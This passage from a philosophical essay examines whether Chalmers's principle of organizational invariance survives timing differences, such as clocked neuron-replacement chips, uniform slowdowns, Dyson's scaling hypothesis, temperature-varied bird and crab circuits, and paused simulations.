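Ticks of 0.1 ms barely change the overall spread. The chip would have to generate artificial noise anyway to match the neuron's, so its designers could reduce that noise slightly to make up for the rounding. But if the neuron's natural standard deviation were only 0.01 ms, the same ticks would triple the spread.

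The point about changing rules has a similar answer. A chip with a fixed response would not match a neuron that learns, so the chip has to learn too. On Chalmers's definition, we can treat the strength of each synapse as part of a component's state, which earlier activity alters according to a rule. The neuron's response to a given stimulus then changes while the underlying rule stays the same. It may be very hard to discover all these rules, and the effects of a mistake in one could grow for years. But this is a reason to doubt that we could build an accurate replacement, and it applies equally to chips with and without clocks.

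### When ticks create or destroy synchrony

The table treats each chip separately. If many chips share a clock, their rounding errors are related, because spikes that would have come at slightly different times now come on the same tick. This can affect which neurons fire together.

Computer simulations of neurons have the same problem when they advance in fixed time steps. Suppose two identical neurons, P and Q, each fire every 10 ms and receive the same input, but Q always fires 0.04 ms after P. A program with steps of 0.1 ms moves each spike to the end of the step in which it occurs, so spikes at 20.01 and 20.05 ms both move to 20.1 ms. The two simulated neurons then start their next cycle in the same state at the same time. Since they are identical and receive the same input, they fire together from then on, although the original neurons never do.

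It can also prevent synchrony. Suppose P and Q influence each other so that the gap between them shrinks by a tenth every cycle. In continuous time, the gap approaches zero. In the program, if Q is one step behind P, the next gap should be 0.09 ms, but the program rounds this up to 0.1 ms, so Q stays one step behind for ever.

A program can avoid both errors by storing the exact time of each spike within its step. This also turns a duration into a state, like the countdown that replaced the delay in A's axon. It works in a simulation because the time of a simulated spike is only a number. A chip connected to living neurons has to send a real spike at a physical time, so if its output can change only at ticks, a more precise number in its memory won't help. Its designers would have to use shorter ticks, or stagger the clocks so that different chips tick at different times.

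Delays matter as well as rounding. *Short Conduction Delays Cause Inhibition Rather than Excitation to Favor Synchrony* reports experiments in which a computer provided the connections between neurons from the entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus. A short delay in these connections was enough to make inhibition, rather than excitation, help the cells fire together. A replacement that matched each neuron's average firing rate but got the delays slightly wrong could therefore produce the opposite pattern of synchrony.

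### Clocked parts in living circuits

Neuroscientists have already connected clocked devices to living neurons, using a method called the dynamic clamp. A computer measures a neuron's voltage, calculates the current that a simulated channel or synapse would produce at that voltage, and injects that current into the cell. It repeats this cycle many times a second. If the computer also simulates a whole neuron, the living cell and the simulated one can influence each other.

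In the early 1990s, Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues connected a simulated neuron to the small group of living neurons that controls rhythmic movements of a lobster's stomach (*Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*). The simulated neuron updated every 0.7 ms, and they adjusted it until it fired at the same point in the rhythm as the living neuron it was modelled on. When they increased one of its simulated currents, it fired more spikes in each burst, which delayed the next burst in a living neuron and slowed the whole rhythm. The simulated neuron therefore took part in the circuit's activity, although the living neuron it was modelled on was still present.

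Another experiment with lobsters came closer to replacing neurons. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego removed important neurons from the 14-cell circuit, which disrupted its rhythm, and then restored the rhythm by adding an electronic neuron (UCSD 1999). The electronic neuron's circuit parts cost $7.50, and its design modeled only a few variables, not the hundreds involved in a real cell.

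This electronic neuron was not clocked, though. Pinto, Varona and colleagues explain in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons* that the group chose analogue circuits, whose voltages vary continuously, because a digital computer would have been slow to solve the equations. The components matched their intended values only to within about 5%. The group tried both analogue circuits and software for the connections between the electronic neurons, and got identical results. This directly compares clockless and clocked versions of the same part, but fairly coarsely, because the group's main measure of synchrony ignored everything faster than 5 cycles per second.

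Similar experiments have used parts of the mammalian brain that are closer to perception. In *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits*, Le Masson and colleagues report building a partly artificial version of the circuit that carries signals from the eye through the thalamus to the cortex. When they strengthened the inhibitory feedback enough, the circuit began to oscillate and its output no longer followed the signals from the simulated eye, as happens in sleep. *Exploring spike transfer through the thalamus using hybrid artificial-biological neuronal networks* (2004) describes the same kind of circuit with artificial neurons that could be either silicon devices or software.

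How fast a dynamic clamp must update depends on what it has to imitate. Desai, Gray and Johnston (2017) say in *A Dynamic Clamp on Every Rig* that a clamp for mammalian cortex must update much more than 10,000 times a second to keep up with changes in voltage and ion channels. Their own system manages about 100,000 updates a second. *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs* reports recordings from retinal cells at 40,000. But 10,000 was enough for *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator*, which examined how a living neuron and a simulated one fall into and out of step.

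*Real-time Control*, a summary of work by a laboratory that develops these systems, reports that even small errors in the timing of the updates substantially distort the shape of a spike but affect the average firing rate much less. A device could therefore be accurate enough if other neurons respond only to how often a cell fires, but not if they respond to the exact shape of each spike.

These experiments show that living neurons can work with clocked parts, at least in small circuits. They have no bearing on whether a clock affects experience, since 14 neurons in a lobster's stomach system can't report experiences. The experimenters also used only a few artificial cells, adjusted them by hand, and did not leave them in place for years of learning. Godfrey-Smith's prediction that small differences will compound over a long replacement therefore remains untested.

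### Whether statistical likeness is enough

If noise prevents even a living brain from repeating itself exactly, we can ask only that a replacement match it statistically. To satisfy the principle of organizational invariance, the match must hold for each component's response to every possible combination of inputs and earlier states. Matching the brain's average firing rate or the overall variability of its spikes is not enough.

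In the mouse experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the neurons that responded to a stimulated cell fired more often, but their variability relative to their average rate did not change. A device built to reproduce only that measure of variability would lose the information about which neuron had fired. Similarly, a machine that played back randomly chosen recordings of Dave's brain would produce spikes with all the right statistics, but none of those spikes would cause any other, just as with the drawings on the wall.

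Since Chalmers allows rules that involve chance, a chip follows the same rule as a neuron if, in each state, it is as likely to fire as the neuron. Dave and his duplicate can therefore have different experiences over an afternoon. The principle guarantees only that they have the same experiences whenever their states match, and that the duplicate's possible experiences are the ones Dave might have had.

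This is enough for the fading qualia argument. Joe might praise the red uniforms a moment later than Dave would have, or mention the yellow ones first. He would still be an attentive, rational person making judgements that Dave could have made, so it would be just as strange if his experience had faded without his noticing.

The dancing qualia argument is more vulnerable, because it compares what happens after the switch with what would have happened without it. If the living circuit and the backup are both noisy, their states will diverge even with the same inputs. Flipping the switch could then suddenly change the signals to the rest of the brain, and Dave might notice something. A switch between two noisy *living* circuits would have the same effect, so this would not be evidence that experience differs in silicon. We could avoid the sudden change by copying the active circuit's state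 into the backup just before each flip. The rest of the brain would then continue as it might have without the switch, and Dave would have no special reason to report a change.

A real chip would match the neuron's probabilities only approximately, so Godfrey-Smith can still say that there is no perfect duplicate. Chalmers can reply that the principle applies to exact matches, and that a very close match should produce very similar experiences. Godfrey-Smith also expects tiny differences in timing to make only tiny differences to experience. They disagree about the combined effect of billions of these differences, and Godfrey-Smith's argument gives no reason to think that the total must be large. If designers can make each error as small as they like by shortening the ticks, they can in principle reduce the total as well.

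### One grain or several

The temporal grain of an organization is the finest difference in timing that counts as a difference in the organization. The evidence does not support a single value in milliseconds. An owl can use a difference of 0.01 ms in when a sound reaches each ear, while the timing of spikes in the cortex can repeat to within 1 ms or vary by tens of milliseconds, depending on the input. Applying the smallest of these values to the whole brain would count many differences that have no effect where they occur.

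A better approach is to apply the same test everywhere and accept that the results will differ from place to place. Researchers already use such a test when they set up a dynamic clamp. *A dynamic clamp protocol to artificially modify cell capacitance* recommends lowering the update rate from the maximum and checking whether the spikes change. If they stay the same, the lower rate is fast enough. In the paper's computer model of a rapidly firing neuron, 20,000 updates a second were enough. For a whole brain, we would have to check whether a change in timing altered the probability of any later state in any neuron.

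Taken strictly, this test sets no lower limit on the delays that matter. In the example of C and D, a delay of 0.01 ms reduces the probability that D fires by about a third of a percentage point, and a delay of 0.001 ms reduces it by about a thirtieth of a point. Noise makes small differences less important but never quite eliminates them, so we have to decide how small a change in probability must be before we ignore it. Chalmers's phrase that noise "washes out" any further precision therefore suggests a sharper boundary than there is.

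Ordinary changes in the brain suggest how much timing error is tolerable. Nerves conduct faster when they are warmer, so a mild fever changes the delays throughout the brain. We don't conclude that feverish people have lost their experiences or that their experiences have become unrecognizable. A clocked chip whose timing errors are smaller than these changes is within limits we already accept for living brains. A critic could object that feverish neurons are still neurons, but that objection concerns what the parts are made of rather than their timing.

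The vagueness of the grain also doesn't support the idea that clocks in themselves prevent experience. We can imagine a series of clocked brains with shorter and shorter ticks, whose probabilities get closer and closer to those of a living brain. If none of them had any experience, however short their ticks, then whether a brain had experience would depend on a difference whose other effects could be made as small as we liked. This is possible, but the data on spike timing give no reason to believe it.

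These tolerances all concern how well the timings of the parts fit one another. If every process in the brain and its surroundings, including the noise, slowed down by the same factor, all the probabilities would stay the same. A passage in *The Conscious Mind* suggests that Chalmers would not count this as a change of organization. He explains that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane because being a hurricane depends partly on non-organizational properties, such as velocity. Billiard balls that very slowly went through the same pattern of causal interactions as a hurricane would have its organization but not its speed, so they would not be a hurricane. He holds that experience, unlike a hurricane, depends on organization alone.

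## Speeding up or slowing down the whole system

The replacement arguments apply only to systems that run at normal speed, because a slower circuit would disrupt the rest of Dave's brain. Near the end of the 1995 paper, Chalmers lists isomorphs that are much faster or slower than the original among the small loopholes in the dancing qualia argument.

If Robot is slow, Chalmers would speed it up until it matches Dave, then run the argument on the faster version. If the argument works, Dave and the fast Robot have the same experiences. The remaining question is whether the slow Robot, which has the same chips and follows the same rules, has those experiences too. Chalmers thinks it would be "quite arbitrary" if a change of speed could invert qualia when nothing else could.

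This passage is more informative about timing than Chalmers's definitions are. If functional organization included durations in seconds, the slow Robot would not be an isomorph, the principle would not apply to it, and there would be no loophole to discuss. Chalmers therefore treats a system's overall speed, like its material, as separate from its organization. This is strong evidence that he did not intend the absolute-duration reading. It doesn't help us choose between the other two, because in a system that is simply "faster or slower", all durations presumably change by the same factor.

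Chalmers discusses a similar loophole, in which experience depends on history. Perhaps someone born in the Southern Hemisphere experiences green where a physically identical twin born in the North experiences red. He finds this implausible because the distant past would have to affect present experience without leaving any mark on the present brain. That objection doesn't apply to speed, which is a feature of the brain's present activity, so he can only object that it would be arbitrary for experience to depend on speed.

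The charge is convincing against inversion, since being slow gives no reason to expect an experience of blue rather than red. It is less convincing against the idea that experience disappears, because someone who thinks experience requires rapid interaction between distant parts of the brain would have reason to expect it to fail at low speeds.

### Slowing down by one per cent at a time

The fading qualia argument can address this possibility because it needs only a series of systems and never mixes fast parts with slow ones. The series starts with Dave at the basketball game. In each later system, everything takes 1% longer than in the previous one, including the players' movements and the signals that reach Dave's eyes and ears. After 70 steps, everything happens at half the original speed. After about 1,735 steps, what took one second in the original system takes a year.

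Suppose the last system feels nothing. Then either a 1% change in speed makes experience vanish at some point in the series, or experience fades gradually. If it fades, some slowed Dave in the middle sees a tepid pink while he praises the bright red uniforms and reasons sensibly about the game. Chalmers has the same reasons as before to doubt that such a person could exist.

The series needs surroundings that slow down along with the brain. Real light and basketballs won't slow down, so we have to imagine an artificial environment that delivers every signal at the right pace. The series also assumes that a very slow system still has beliefs. We can chat with the half-silicon Joe at the game, but a Dave who ran a million times slower would take several days to say a word. We could only appreciate how reasonable he was by speeding up a recording of him.

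A critic could therefore say that thinking itself requires a certain pace, so that judgement and experience fade together and nobody is ever badly wrong about their own experience. But the slowed Dave, unlike someone falling asleep, can still tell similar shades apart. The critic would have to explain why Dave's discriminations no longer count as thoughts when they have the same causes and effects as before.

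Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out a gradual drift from red to blue along the series, because, as in the silicon case, none of the systems in between would be seriously mistaken about its own experience. To rule that out, we need to change the speed of one person's brain while they look at something red.

### Changing the speed of a simulation

Suppose a computer simulates Dave and the whole arena, and the operator halves its speed for a while during the game. Each simulated state still leads to the next by the same rules, so the same neurons fire at the same simulated times, the players make the same shots, and Dave says the same things about the uniforms. The slowdown leaves traces outside the simulation, such as a line in the operator's notes, but none in any simulated state.

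If the system's speed affected colour experience, Dave would see the uniforms turn from red to blue each time the operator changed the speed, yet he would never notice. Chalmers's principle that attentive, rational people notice large changes in their experience would then be false. This is a version of the dancing qualia argument that changes the system's speed instead of switching to silicon.

It assumes that the simulated Dave has experiences at some speed, which a biological theorist would deny. It also has a weakness that the original does not, because the parts of the brain that handle memory and judgment change speed together with the parts that handle vision. Chalmers replaced only about a tenth of the brain at once, so most of Dave stayed the same and could have registered a difference. Van Heuveln and his co-authors objected to the original argument on the grounds that a person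 whose experience of red became blue might also remember it as having always been blue, and this objection is stronger when the whole brain changes.

Slowing only a tenth of the simulated brain wouldn't avoid the problem, because the rest would have to wait for it at every step. But we can slow the whole brain more gradually. If the operator lowered the speed by 1% every simulated minute, it would take 70 minutes to reach half speed, and it would be hard to believe that a new person had come into existence during that time. The critic would still have to say that Dave's memories of red were turning, unnoticed, into memories of something else. This is possible only because we have allowed that memories can go wrong without any change in the states that store them.

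The way we slow the computer also matters. In a discussion of Mogensen's *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a commenter points out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait before the next signals start but doesn't make the signals travel more slowly. The hardware therefore doesn't slow down evenly, even though the simulated brain does. The commenter thinks the extra waiting matters no more than a period of unconsciousness would. To slow the hardware evenly, we would have to slow the signals too.

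### Dyson's scaling hypothesis

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson described what a completely even slowdown would involve. He wanted to know whether life could continue for ever in a universe that keeps getting colder, and he assumed that consciousness depends on structure and not on a particular kind of matter. His "biological scaling hypothesis" concerns a copy of a living creature whose Hamiltonian is

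*H*<sub>c</sub> = *λUHU*<sup>−1</sup>.

A Hamiltonian is the operator that represents a system's energy and determines how its quantum state changes. *H* is the creature's Hamiltonian and *H*<sub>c</sub> is the copy's. The unitary operator *U* pairs each state of the creature with a state of the copy, and *λ* is a positive number. If *λ* is ½, every energy in the copy is half the creature's corresponding energy.

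The effect on speed follows from the Schrödinger equation. If the creature starts in state *ψ*(0), its state at time *t* is

*ψ*(*t*) = *e*<sup>−*iHt*/*ħ*</sup>*ψ*(0),

where *ħ* is a constant. The copy starts in the paired state *Uψ*(0), so its state at time *t* is

*e*<sup>−*iλUHU*<sup>−1</sup>*t*/*ħ*</sup>*Uψ*(0) = *Ue*<sup>−*iH*(*λt*)/*ħ*</sup>*ψ*(0) = *Uψ*(*λt*).

When *λ* is ½, the copy's state after ten seconds therefore corresponds to the original's state after five. This holds for every part of the copy, down to its atoms. Dyson also multiplies the temperature of the surroundings by *λ*, so if a creature lives at 300 kelvin (27°C), its half-speed copy lives at 150 kelvin. He claims the copy would be alive and "subjectively identical to the original creature", with all its vital functions slowed by the factor *λ*.

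On this hypothesis, the time a creature experiences depends on its temperature *θ* as well as on the clock. Dyson defines subjective time as

*u*(*t*) = *f* ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*t*</sup> *θ*(*t*′) d*t*′,

with *f* = 1/(300 kelvin-seconds). At 300 kelvin, a creature has one unit of subjective time per second, which Dyson takes to be roughly one moment of human consciousness. Its copy at 150 kelvin has one unit every two seconds.

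Dyson's hypothesis compares different creatures, each built for its own temperature, so he was not suggesting that we could slow people down by chilling them. A lizard that cools down remains the same lizard, and its metabolism changes exponentially with temperature, not in proportion to it. We also couldn't build the half-speed copy from the same atoms, because we can't halve the energies of their chemical bonds. Dyson thought life might eventually take a very different form, such as a cloud of electrically charged dust.

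The calculation proves that the copy goes through corresponding states at a lower speed, but not that the copy is subjectively identical, which a defender of the absolute-duration reading would deny. Dyson said that no experiment could yet test the hypothesis. He did show that quantum mechanics permits a perfectly uniform slowdown, so the relative-duration reading can apply at every level of detail.

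### Time dilation

Relativity seems to offer a real example of harmless slowing. Suppose a traveller passes the Earth at about 87% of the speed of light. Measured from the Earth, every process in her brain takes about twice as long as usual. If her speed were within about five parts in 10<sup>16</sup> of the speed of light, one second of her thoughts would take a year. Yet we expect her to feel normal, which might suggest that slowing a brain makes no difference to its experiences.

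But nothing has slowed down by the traveller's own clock. Her "proper time" is the time that an ideal clock would measure if it moved along with her. Her headache lasts longer in some observers' frames than in others, but all observers agree on its proper time. Mogensen uses proper time to explain how a pain can have an objective duration despite relativity.

A defender of the absolute-duration reading can likewise say that the durations that matter are those in the system's own proper time. The traveller's neurons then have the same timing as ours. A slowed simulation on a desk does not, because it takes longer by a clock on the same desk. Time dilation therefore refutes only the crude view that experience depends on durations measured by any observer at all. That view fails anyway, since by the traveller's measurements our brains are the ones that have slowed down.

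Proper time is less helpful for a mind whose parts are far apart. It is defined along a single path through space and time, which works for a human brain because all its parts follow nearly the same path. In Suber's example, where people carry pennies between pails that may be light years apart, the pails could move relative to one another, and clocks beside them would then measure different durations for the same thought. The absolute-duration reading would need a rule for choosing between the clocks, but an order-only reading would not, because when one event causes another, all observers agree on which came first.

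We define the second by counting oscillations of radiation from caesium atoms, so when we say that a process takes a year instead of a second, we are comparing it with something that has no part in the process. Defenders of the absolute-duration reading can reply that durations exist whether or not we use caesium to measure them. But they then have to explain why experience should depend on a quantity that makes no difference to how the parts of the brain affect one another.

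### Finches, canaries and crabs

Biologists have changed the speed of real neural circuits by changing their temperature. The results show how close living tissue comes to a uniform slowdown.

A male zebra finch repeats a song motif that lasts 0.5 to 1 second and consists of syllables of about 100 milliseconds each. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, used small electric coolers to cool HVC, a brain region that helps control song, in ten finches. Cooling slowed every bird's song and made the motifs 16.9% to 44.9% longer. The stretching was similar at different timescales.

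| Part of the song | Average lengthening per °C of cooling |
|---|---|
| Structure within syllables | 2.88% |
| Time from one syllable's start to the next | 3.05% |
| Time from one motif's start to the next | 3.19% |
| Silent gaps between syllables | 3.70% |

The sounds changed only slightly. When Long and Fee cooled RA, the next region along the pathway, by as much as 10°C, they found that the song's timing changed no more than the slight cooling of HVC could explain. They suggest that neurons in HVC activate one another in a chain, like falling dominoes, and that cooling delays each step.

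Smaller changes happen naturally. Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, found that a male finch's brain warms by about 0.9°C within two minutes of meeting a female. His song gradually speeds up by about 3% per degree of warming. Meeting a female can therefore change the speed of this circuit by about three steps in the one-per-cent series.

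Further cooling can break the pattern. In *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway*, Goldin, Alonso and colleagues (2013) cooled HVC in seven canaries. All seven sang longer syllables at first. In the four whose HVC cooled by more than 5°C, some syllables then broke into shorter ones. The paper's model attributes this to the circuits that control breathing, which HVC drives but which have their own rhythm. For example, breathing might follow every second pulse from HVC, then switch to following every pulse once the pulses are slow enough. In this model, the syllables break because cooling slows one region and not the rest of the bird, much as the owl's brain slowed while the air did not.

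The crab *Cancer borealis* provides a better example of a whole circuit changing speed. A small group of neurons controls the rhythm with which its stomach filters food. Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, warmed seven preparations of these neurons from 7°C to 23°C. The rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, shortening each cycle from about 1.4 seconds to 0.34 seconds. But the neurons kept firing at the same points in the cycle, so an event halfway through it came 0.7 seconds after the start at 7°C and 0.17 seconds after the start at 23°C.

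On the relative-duration reading, the crab's circuit keeps its organization while its speed quadruples if we describe it by its bursts of activity, but not if we describe it in finer detail. Tang and colleagues measured how quickly one of the currents in a neuron switches on and off. Their figures imply that over the same 16 degrees, the current switches on about six times faster and off about eight times faster. The durations of these processes change relative to the cycle, yet the phases of the rhythm stay the same. So the relative-duration reading, like Chalmers's original definition, gives different results depending on how finely we divide the system.

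This stability is not automatic. Tang and colleagues tested 1,270 model neurons that fired in bursts. They made all the currents switch on and off faster by the same factor as the temperature rose, but only 60.5% of the models kept bursting at a steadily increasing rate. This was not a uniform change of speed, because it didn't speed up every process in the cell. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* reports that a model of the whole circuit can keep its phases constant, but that suitable values for its 31 current strengths and 24 temperature sensitivities are virtually impossible to find at random. *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response* (Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that blocking a single current in the living circuit made some of the phases shift as the temperature rose.

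These experiments make it harder to say that a brain must run at one exact speed to have its organization. If it did, animals whose temperature varies would keep changing organization even though their behaviour kept the same form. None of the experiments measured experience, however, and the crab's circuit may well have none.

### How long an experience lasts and how long it feels

Asking whether slowing matters conflates what an experience is like, how long it lasts by the clock, and how long it feels. On any view, if Dave and his surroundings run at half speed, his headache lasts twice as long by the clock. The principle of organizational invariance implies that the headache is qualitatively the same, which is compatible with its lasting longer. A defender of the order-only reading can therefore say that the year-long process has an experience like the original's, spread over a year, rather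 than one that lasts a second.

Felt duration is harder to describe. In "Welfare and Felt Duration", Mogensen distinguishes it from judged duration, which is only a belief about how much time has passed. Someone who suffers for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. A difference in felt duration has to be a difference in the experience itself, and Mogensen examines two theories of what that difference might be.

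Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips propose that felt duration depends on how fast our thoughts move compared with the events we perceive. This would explain why time seems to slow down in emergencies. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Carla Merino-Rajme proposes that experience comes in discrete frames, and that an event feels longer the more frames it takes up.

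If everything slows down together, both theories imply that felt duration stays the same. Dave has as many thoughts during a free throw as at normal speed, and the free throw takes up as many frames. We should therefore expect a uniform slowdown to change only the clock duration. If only Dave's brain slows down, he has fewer thoughts during the free throw, it takes up fewer frames, and the players seem to move unusually fast.

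Mogensen thinks clock duration may still matter to a person's welfare. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain, and compares one second of this pain with two. We can pair each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment 2*t* of the longer one, and the mind could not tell the paired moments apart. But the two-second pain seems worse. He concludes that two pains can match moment by moment without being equally bad.

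The example shows that such a pairing is not enough, but it doesn't show that slowing a pain makes it worse. Mogensen stipulates that at every moment the mind is aware of a stretch of a few milliseconds, and that this stretch is equally long in both cases. If it lasts 5 milliseconds, the one-second pain contains 200 such stretches end to end, and the two-second pain contains 400. If we had slowed the one-second pain to half speed, it would contain 200 stretches of 10 milliseconds each. The two-second pain contains twice as much of the process, while the slowed pain contains the same amount at a lower speed. We can therefore agree that the two-second pain is worse than the one-second pain without deciding whether the slowed pain is too.

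### What a model without time can tell us

In Mogensen's example, simulations of Simone's life run at different speeds. Many people nevertheless think that these lives must be equally good or bad for her copies. One of their arguments is that every run performs the same computation. If the mind is the kind of computation a Turing machine performs, how long it takes should not matter.

Mogensen replies that experience unfolds in time, so a model without time is incomplete, and that the argument rests on mistaking this gap for a fact about the mind. This is like inferring that a city is flat because its street map shows no hills. Even defenders of computational theories answered van Gelder and Port by adding assumptions about timing to their models.

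However, the opposing view doesn't depend on computation or Turing machines. We can imagine two brains in which all the same physical events happen, but twice as fast in one as in the other, so that signals travel at double the speed and the intervals between spikes are half as long. It seems natural to say that the two brains have the same experiences.

This avoids Mogensen's objection only if we don't justify the claim by describing the brains as the same sequence of states, since that description would leave out time just as a Turing machine does. We then have to rely on a direct judgement about the two brains, which the fading series and the simulated change of speed support to some extent. Mogensen has removed one argument that clock time is irrelevant, but he hasn't shown that it is relevant. The fact that experience unfolds in time implies that an experience takes some time, but not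 that a particular kind of experience has to take a particular amount.

Pruss (2024) argues that if computation is enough for a mind, a whole conscious life could happen in an instant. He imagines a world where two kinds of particle behave like the cells of the Game of Life, a simple set of rules that can carry out any computation. When a few particles appear, they instantly produce others in an endless line through space, and every particle vanishes by the next moment. The steps of the computation occur at different positions along the line, rather than at different times as in an ordinary computer.

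Speeding a system up by any finite factor preserves the order of its events in time, but in Pruss's world only the order of dependence is left. If the word "previous" in Chalmers's definition means earlier in time, a defender of the order-only reading can accept any finite speed and still reject Pruss's case.

### Requirements to run at the original speed

Some versions of functionalism include a condition on speed. In 2024 Euan McLean distinguished a theoretical from a practical version of computational functionalism. The practical version claims that a simulation of a brain would have the brain's experiences if it ran at the same speed as the real world on a computer that could fit on Earth. The size limit suggests that these conditions are meant to restrict the claim to machines we might actually build. A person could accept the practical version and also believe that a slower simulation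 would be conscious.

Campero and colleagues discuss the objection that physical time matters to consciousness. Someone who holds this view would need the condition for a different reason, because running at the right speed would be part of what makes the simulation conscious. This stronger condition must allow some variation in speed, since a brain's own speed varies with its temperature. If a finch can sing 3% faster after meeting a female and remain the same kind of conscious creature, a simulation that runs 3% fast should be acceptable too. Any limit beyond that would need support from a theory of why experience depends on speed, which the condition doesn't supply.

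In "Fast Thinking" (1987), a reply to Searle, Daniel Dennett argued that speed matters to intelligence. On his view, a creature is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is, if it can't work out what is happening around it in time to protect itself. For example, it is no use to an antelope to recognize a lion an hour after the lion has pounced. The same argument gives a reason to doubt that a person following a rule book, as in Searle's Chinese room, could match a Chinese speaker in practice.

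But how fast a creature has to think depends on its surroundings. The same antelope would be quick enough if the lion were equally slow. Dennett's argument therefore concerns a creature's speed relative to its environment, which a uniform slowdown doesn't change. His argument also concerns success in dealing with the world, which experience doesn't seem to require, since people have vivid dreams while they are unable to escape from anything. Dennett would resist a sharp division between experience and what a creature is able to do. Even if he is right, the creature keeps the relevant abilities when it and its world slow down together.

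## Pauses, uneven steps and serial simulation

A uniform slowdown leaves the ratios between durations unchanged, so it can't distinguish the order-only reading from the relative-duration reading. To distinguish them, we need cases where the ratios change but events keep their order and still depend on one another.

### A pause of a thousand years

Campero and colleagues quote a question from Shiller: if someone pauses a computation for 1,000 years midway through an experience, does the experience stretch over the whole interval, or does the subject feel nothing during the pause?

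Suppose the computer that simulates Dave and the basketball arena stops between steps 100 and 101, while he has a headache, and restarts a thousand years later. Step 101 is the same as it would have been without the pause. Dave finishes the sentence he was speaking and remembers no gap. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) makes a similar point about language models, which produce text one small piece at a time, each by a separate computation. A pause between two pieces, however long, would not change the text. The paper contrasts this with a child catching a ball and a mouse running from a cat, because the ball and the cat would keep moving while the brain was paused. Dave misses nothing, though, because his arena stops when he does.

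Perhaps the headache lasts for the whole thousand years. The wording of Chalmers's principle seems to support this. The principle concerns systems that are in corresponding states "at the time in question", and throughout the pause the computer is in a state that Dave's brain would have been in for about a millisecond. If organization and present state determine the experience at each moment, the computer has the headache at every moment of the pause.

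Block gives some further support in *Troubles with Functionalism*. He argues that a system's organization at a given time depends on what it would do if it were in other states or received other inputs, so it could have an organization even if it existed "for only an instant". A paused computer would still go from any state to the right next state, though a thousand years late, and Chalmers's implementation condition allows any delay. But a computer that nobody will ever restart would never reach the next state. The two computers could be exactly alike during the pause, so whether Dave has a headache in year 500 would depend on what an operator does in year 1,000.

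We can avoid this result by attributing experiences to stretches of activity rather than single moments. Dave's headache then stops and resumes. We say that a football match lasts from kick-off to the final whistle even though it has a break in the middle, so part of the disagreement is only about how to date an experience. Whether Dave feels anything in year 500 is a separate question, and on this view he does not.

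The remaining answer is that the experience under way at step 100 never occurs, because an experience needs an unbroken stretch of activity. *Causal Event Networks* (2014) asks whether consciousness would bridge the gap if we ran a brain-like machine in steps years apart. It proposes that consciousness builds up as computations accumulate and collapses when their density drops, which might imply that the experience never occurs. If density means computations per second, a long pause would destroy whatever was building up. But the paper also describes it as easy to believe that a brain and its inputs could run faster with the same result, which suggests that no particular rate of computation matters.

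On the order-only reading, the paused computer keeps Dave's organization, so the principle implies that he has the same headache he would have had without the pause. The principle doesn't determine whether the headache stretches across the pause or stops and then resumes. On the relative-duration reading, any part of the run that includes the pause has the wrong ratios, so the principle implies nothing about that part, though the parts before and after still match. The absolute-duration reading gives the same results as the relative-duration reading if the computer otherwise runs at the brain's normal speed.

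Strictly applied, the relative-duration reading counts even a microsecond's pause as a change in functional organization. Such pauses are common in computers. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller 2025) points out that clusters of graphics processors often interweave the computations for many chat responses. Work on one response can wait while the processors handle another. Defenders of the relative-duration reading could ignore short waits, but they would have to specify the longest wait that can be ignored.

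The fading argument gives some reason to think that the length of a pause doesn't affect the experiences on either side of it. If a pause starts at one millisecond and grows 1% longer with each new run, it lasts a thousand years after about 3,120 runs. If long pauses dimmed Dave's experience afterwards, then in some run he would see a tepid pink and call it bright red, even though he was thinking rationally. We can't use the argument to work out what happens during the pause, because Dave makes no judgements then that could be wrong.

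### One tick per millennium

Shiller also imagines a machine whose clock ticks once every thousand years, so that it "sits motionless for centuries", and asks whether its experiences would be periodic. Unlike the single pause, this clock makes every step equally long, so on the relative-duration reading the machine keeps its organization if we count only its states at the ticks.

A computer that ticks once every millennium has a different ratio of activity to stillness from an ordinary computer. After each tick, its parts change for a tiny fraction of a second and then hold still for the rest of the millennium. In an ordinary computer, the same changes take up a much larger share of the time between ticks.

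If experience requires unbroken activity, the slow clock is worse than the single pause, because it prevents any experience from beginning, while the pause only interrupts one. On the relative-duration reading, the pause is worse if we count only the states at ticks. Someone who doubts that the millennium machine is conscious is therefore probably worried about its stillness, not about ratios of durations.

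Shiller imagines a machine that takes in a frozen brain and produces another frozen brain in the state that would naturally come next. It then takes in the new brain, and so on. Shiller thinks this series might have no unified experience, or no experience at all, even if functionalism is true. The states occur in the right order, and each brain depends on the one before it, but no neuron ever acts on another because the machine produces each new state.

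### One worker for the whole brain

Chalmers arrives at something similar by merging the demons that have replaced a brain's neurons until only one is left. The 1995 paper presents this as an extension of the fading qualia argument, with homunculi, or tiny people, in place of the demons. They gradually "double up" on their jobs, keeping written records of the state of each component, until one homunculus does everything and marks on paper have replaced the neurons' states. Chalmers calls him only a "causal facilitator", who makes sure that each mark depends on the earlier marks in the right way. The experiences would belong to the whole system, not to him.

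When one clerk does the work of two, simultaneous events become a sequence. In the pair from the beginning, A takes B's previous state and B takes the opposite of A's previous state. If A is 0 and B is 1, both should be 1 after the next step. Two clerks can change their cards at the same moment, but a single clerk who changes A's card first will then read A as 1 and wrongly set B to 0. She needs a second sheet, where she can write both new values while the old ones are still legible on the first.

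For a while, the second sheet contains A's new value and nothing for B. The original pair was never in such a state. To count the clerk's work as the same organization, we have to ignore unfinished sheets and say that the system changes state only when she starts using the completed one.

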